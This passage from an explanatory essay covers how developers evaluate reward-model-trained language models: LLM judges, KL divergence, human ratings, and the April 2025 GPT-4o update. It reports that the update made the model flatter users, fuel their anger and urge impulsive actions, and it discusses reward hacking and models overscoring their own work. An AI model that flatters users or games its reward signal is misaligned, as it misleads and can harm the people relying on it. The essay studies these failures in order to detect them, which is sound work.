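The simplest alternative is to have the new model answer a set of prompts and use another language model to judge the answers, often by counting how many beat an older model's. This win rate can reveal reliance on unsupported responses because it is based on the new model's own answers. But the judge may make the same mistakes as the reward model.

Landesberg and Narayan tested a similar approach with scores instead of win rates, using GPT-4.1 nano as a cheap judge. Its raw scores ranked 91% of model pairs correctly. But in 50 repetitions, the 95% confidence intervals never contained the true values, because they accounted for sampling noise but not for the judge's bias. They then used GPT-5's scores on a small share of the responses to learn how to predict GPT-5's scores from the cheap judge's scores and the response's length. This raised the share of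 pairs ranked correctly to 94%, and improved intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time.

The translation comes from the old model's responses, so it may be wrong for the new model's. The developer can check by collecting 50–200 accurate labels on the new model's responses and seeing whether the translated scores are right on average. The scores were right on average for most of the models, but for the unhelpful one they were too high by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Testing a reward model in the same way would directly measure its extrapolation error. However, the unhelpful model's error was easy to detect, and the check can miss errors in opposite directions because they can cancel out in the average.

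The judge should also not have been used in training. *EnGRICH* (2026), for example, trained otherwise identical policies with four different reward models, then evaluated them with judges unrelated to any of the four. A separate judge can still favor the same features as the reward model, such as length. Models are particularly unreliable at scoring their own work. When GPT-4o mini scored its own code, Landesberg and Narayan found that even the translated scores were 6.5 points too high on a 100-point scale.

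KL divergence from the reference model takes little compute to calculate on fresh responses, and a high value is a good reason to inspect them. A low value is weak evidence that the responses are safe, because the divergence measures only how far the model has moved. Kim and colleagues used each reward model they tested to pick the best of 1,024 answers, which corresponds to a divergence of 5.93 nats, yet the degree of overoptimisation varied widely. A low average can also hide a complete change on a minority of prompts, as in the earlier example of a policy that changed treatment for 1% of states.

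Human ratings of fresh responses are the most direct check, since people judge what the model now does. They work well for common faults but less well for rare ones. If raters find nothing wrong in 1,000 randomly chosen responses, the true rate of bad responses could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. If each person received one response a week, a rate of 0.3% would mean 1.5 million bad responses a week. Raters can also approve of something harmful, and collecting more ratings does not correct this.

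### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Companies often release a model in stages, first to staff, then to a small group of users, then to everyone. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, but missed a serious fault. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

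The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and others involved memory and more recent data. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings also sometimes favour agreeable answers, which probably made the problem worse.

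Offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and the A/B tests did not measure it in enough detail. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", although nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI chose the positive test results over these impressions and launched the update.

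The rollout ran from 24 to 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

Afterwards, OpenAI committed to treating behaviour problems as grounds to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence is testers' impressions. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process, planned an optional early-testing phase for some updates, and promised to give hands-on testing more weight. In its first statement, OpenAI had said that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

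The episode looks mainly like a case of the wrong reward. If extrapolation had been the main cause, users would have disliked the new responses despite the high scores from the training signals. But users who tried the new model approved of it. More thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its most flattering answers might well have confirmed the high scores.

Extrapolation may have contributed in two ways. OpenAI tested each change separately, so the tests did not cover the behaviour that the changes produced together. And a rating of one answer is weak evidence of how weeks of flattery affect someone, so the long-term effects were outside the data. OpenAI's account doesn't include reward scores or the frequency of flattering answers in the training data, so outsiders can't tell how much either problem mattered.

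Either problem can lead to reward hacking, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes as making decisions with a misspecified reward model. To tell which problem is present, a developer can collect the same kind of rating on the new model's responses. If the ratings are lower than the reward model predicted, it has extrapolated badly. If they match the prediction but the responses are still harmful, the ratings measure the wrong thing.

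### Carrying over the checks from medicine

Each of the main checks on learned treatment policies has a counterpart for language models, and developers or researchers have tried most of these counterparts at least in part.

| Check in medicine | Counterpart for a language model | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size | The same formula, applied to stored responses weighted for the new model | Yes. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) uses it to monitor training. In evaluation, Landesberg and Narayan found that a high value can mislead. |
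| Naive baselines, such as random doses | A deliberately poor model that the evaluation should rank last | Yes. Landesberg and Narayan included an unhelpful model. |
| Independent evaluation data | New prompts, and a judge that played no part in training | Yes. Malik and colleagues used mostly unpublished prompts, and *EnGRICH* used independent judges. |
| Intervals in place of single scores | A range that allows for the judge's errors and for kinds of response that nobody has rated | In part. The intervals from Landesberg and Narayan allow for errors in translating the judge's scores, but not for unrated kinds of response. |
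| Expert review of disagreements | People read the responses where the old and new models, or two judges, differ most | In part. OpenAI's experts try each new model, but its account does not mention a search for disagreements. |

A developer could use a more demanding naive baseline than an unhelpful model. In the sepsis studies, some estimates ranked random doses above the doctors' doses, which revealed that those estimates were unreliable. The developer could add a compliment and a paragraph of padding to each of the old model's answers, then have the judge compare them with the originals. If the padded answers win more than half the time, the judge rewards flattery or length, and a similar gain by the new model is little evidence that its answers are better.

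The developer could also easily calculate intervals like those for ICU-Sepsis, which allow for any outcome of an unsupported dose. Suppose a new model wins 52% of comparisons on the kinds of response people have rated, but 10% of its responses are of a kind nobody has rated. Its overall win rate could then be anywhere from 46.8% to 56.8%, so the developer can't tell whether it beats the old model. The developer can fix this by having people rate the unrated 10%.

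Reviewing responses on which the reward model and an independent judge disagree would help most with rare faults. If 1% of 20,000 responses are harmful but get high scores from the reward model, a random sample of 200 will contain about two of them. If the judge gives those harmful responses low scores, many of them should be among the 200 responses where the two scores differ most, and people could read those 200 instead.
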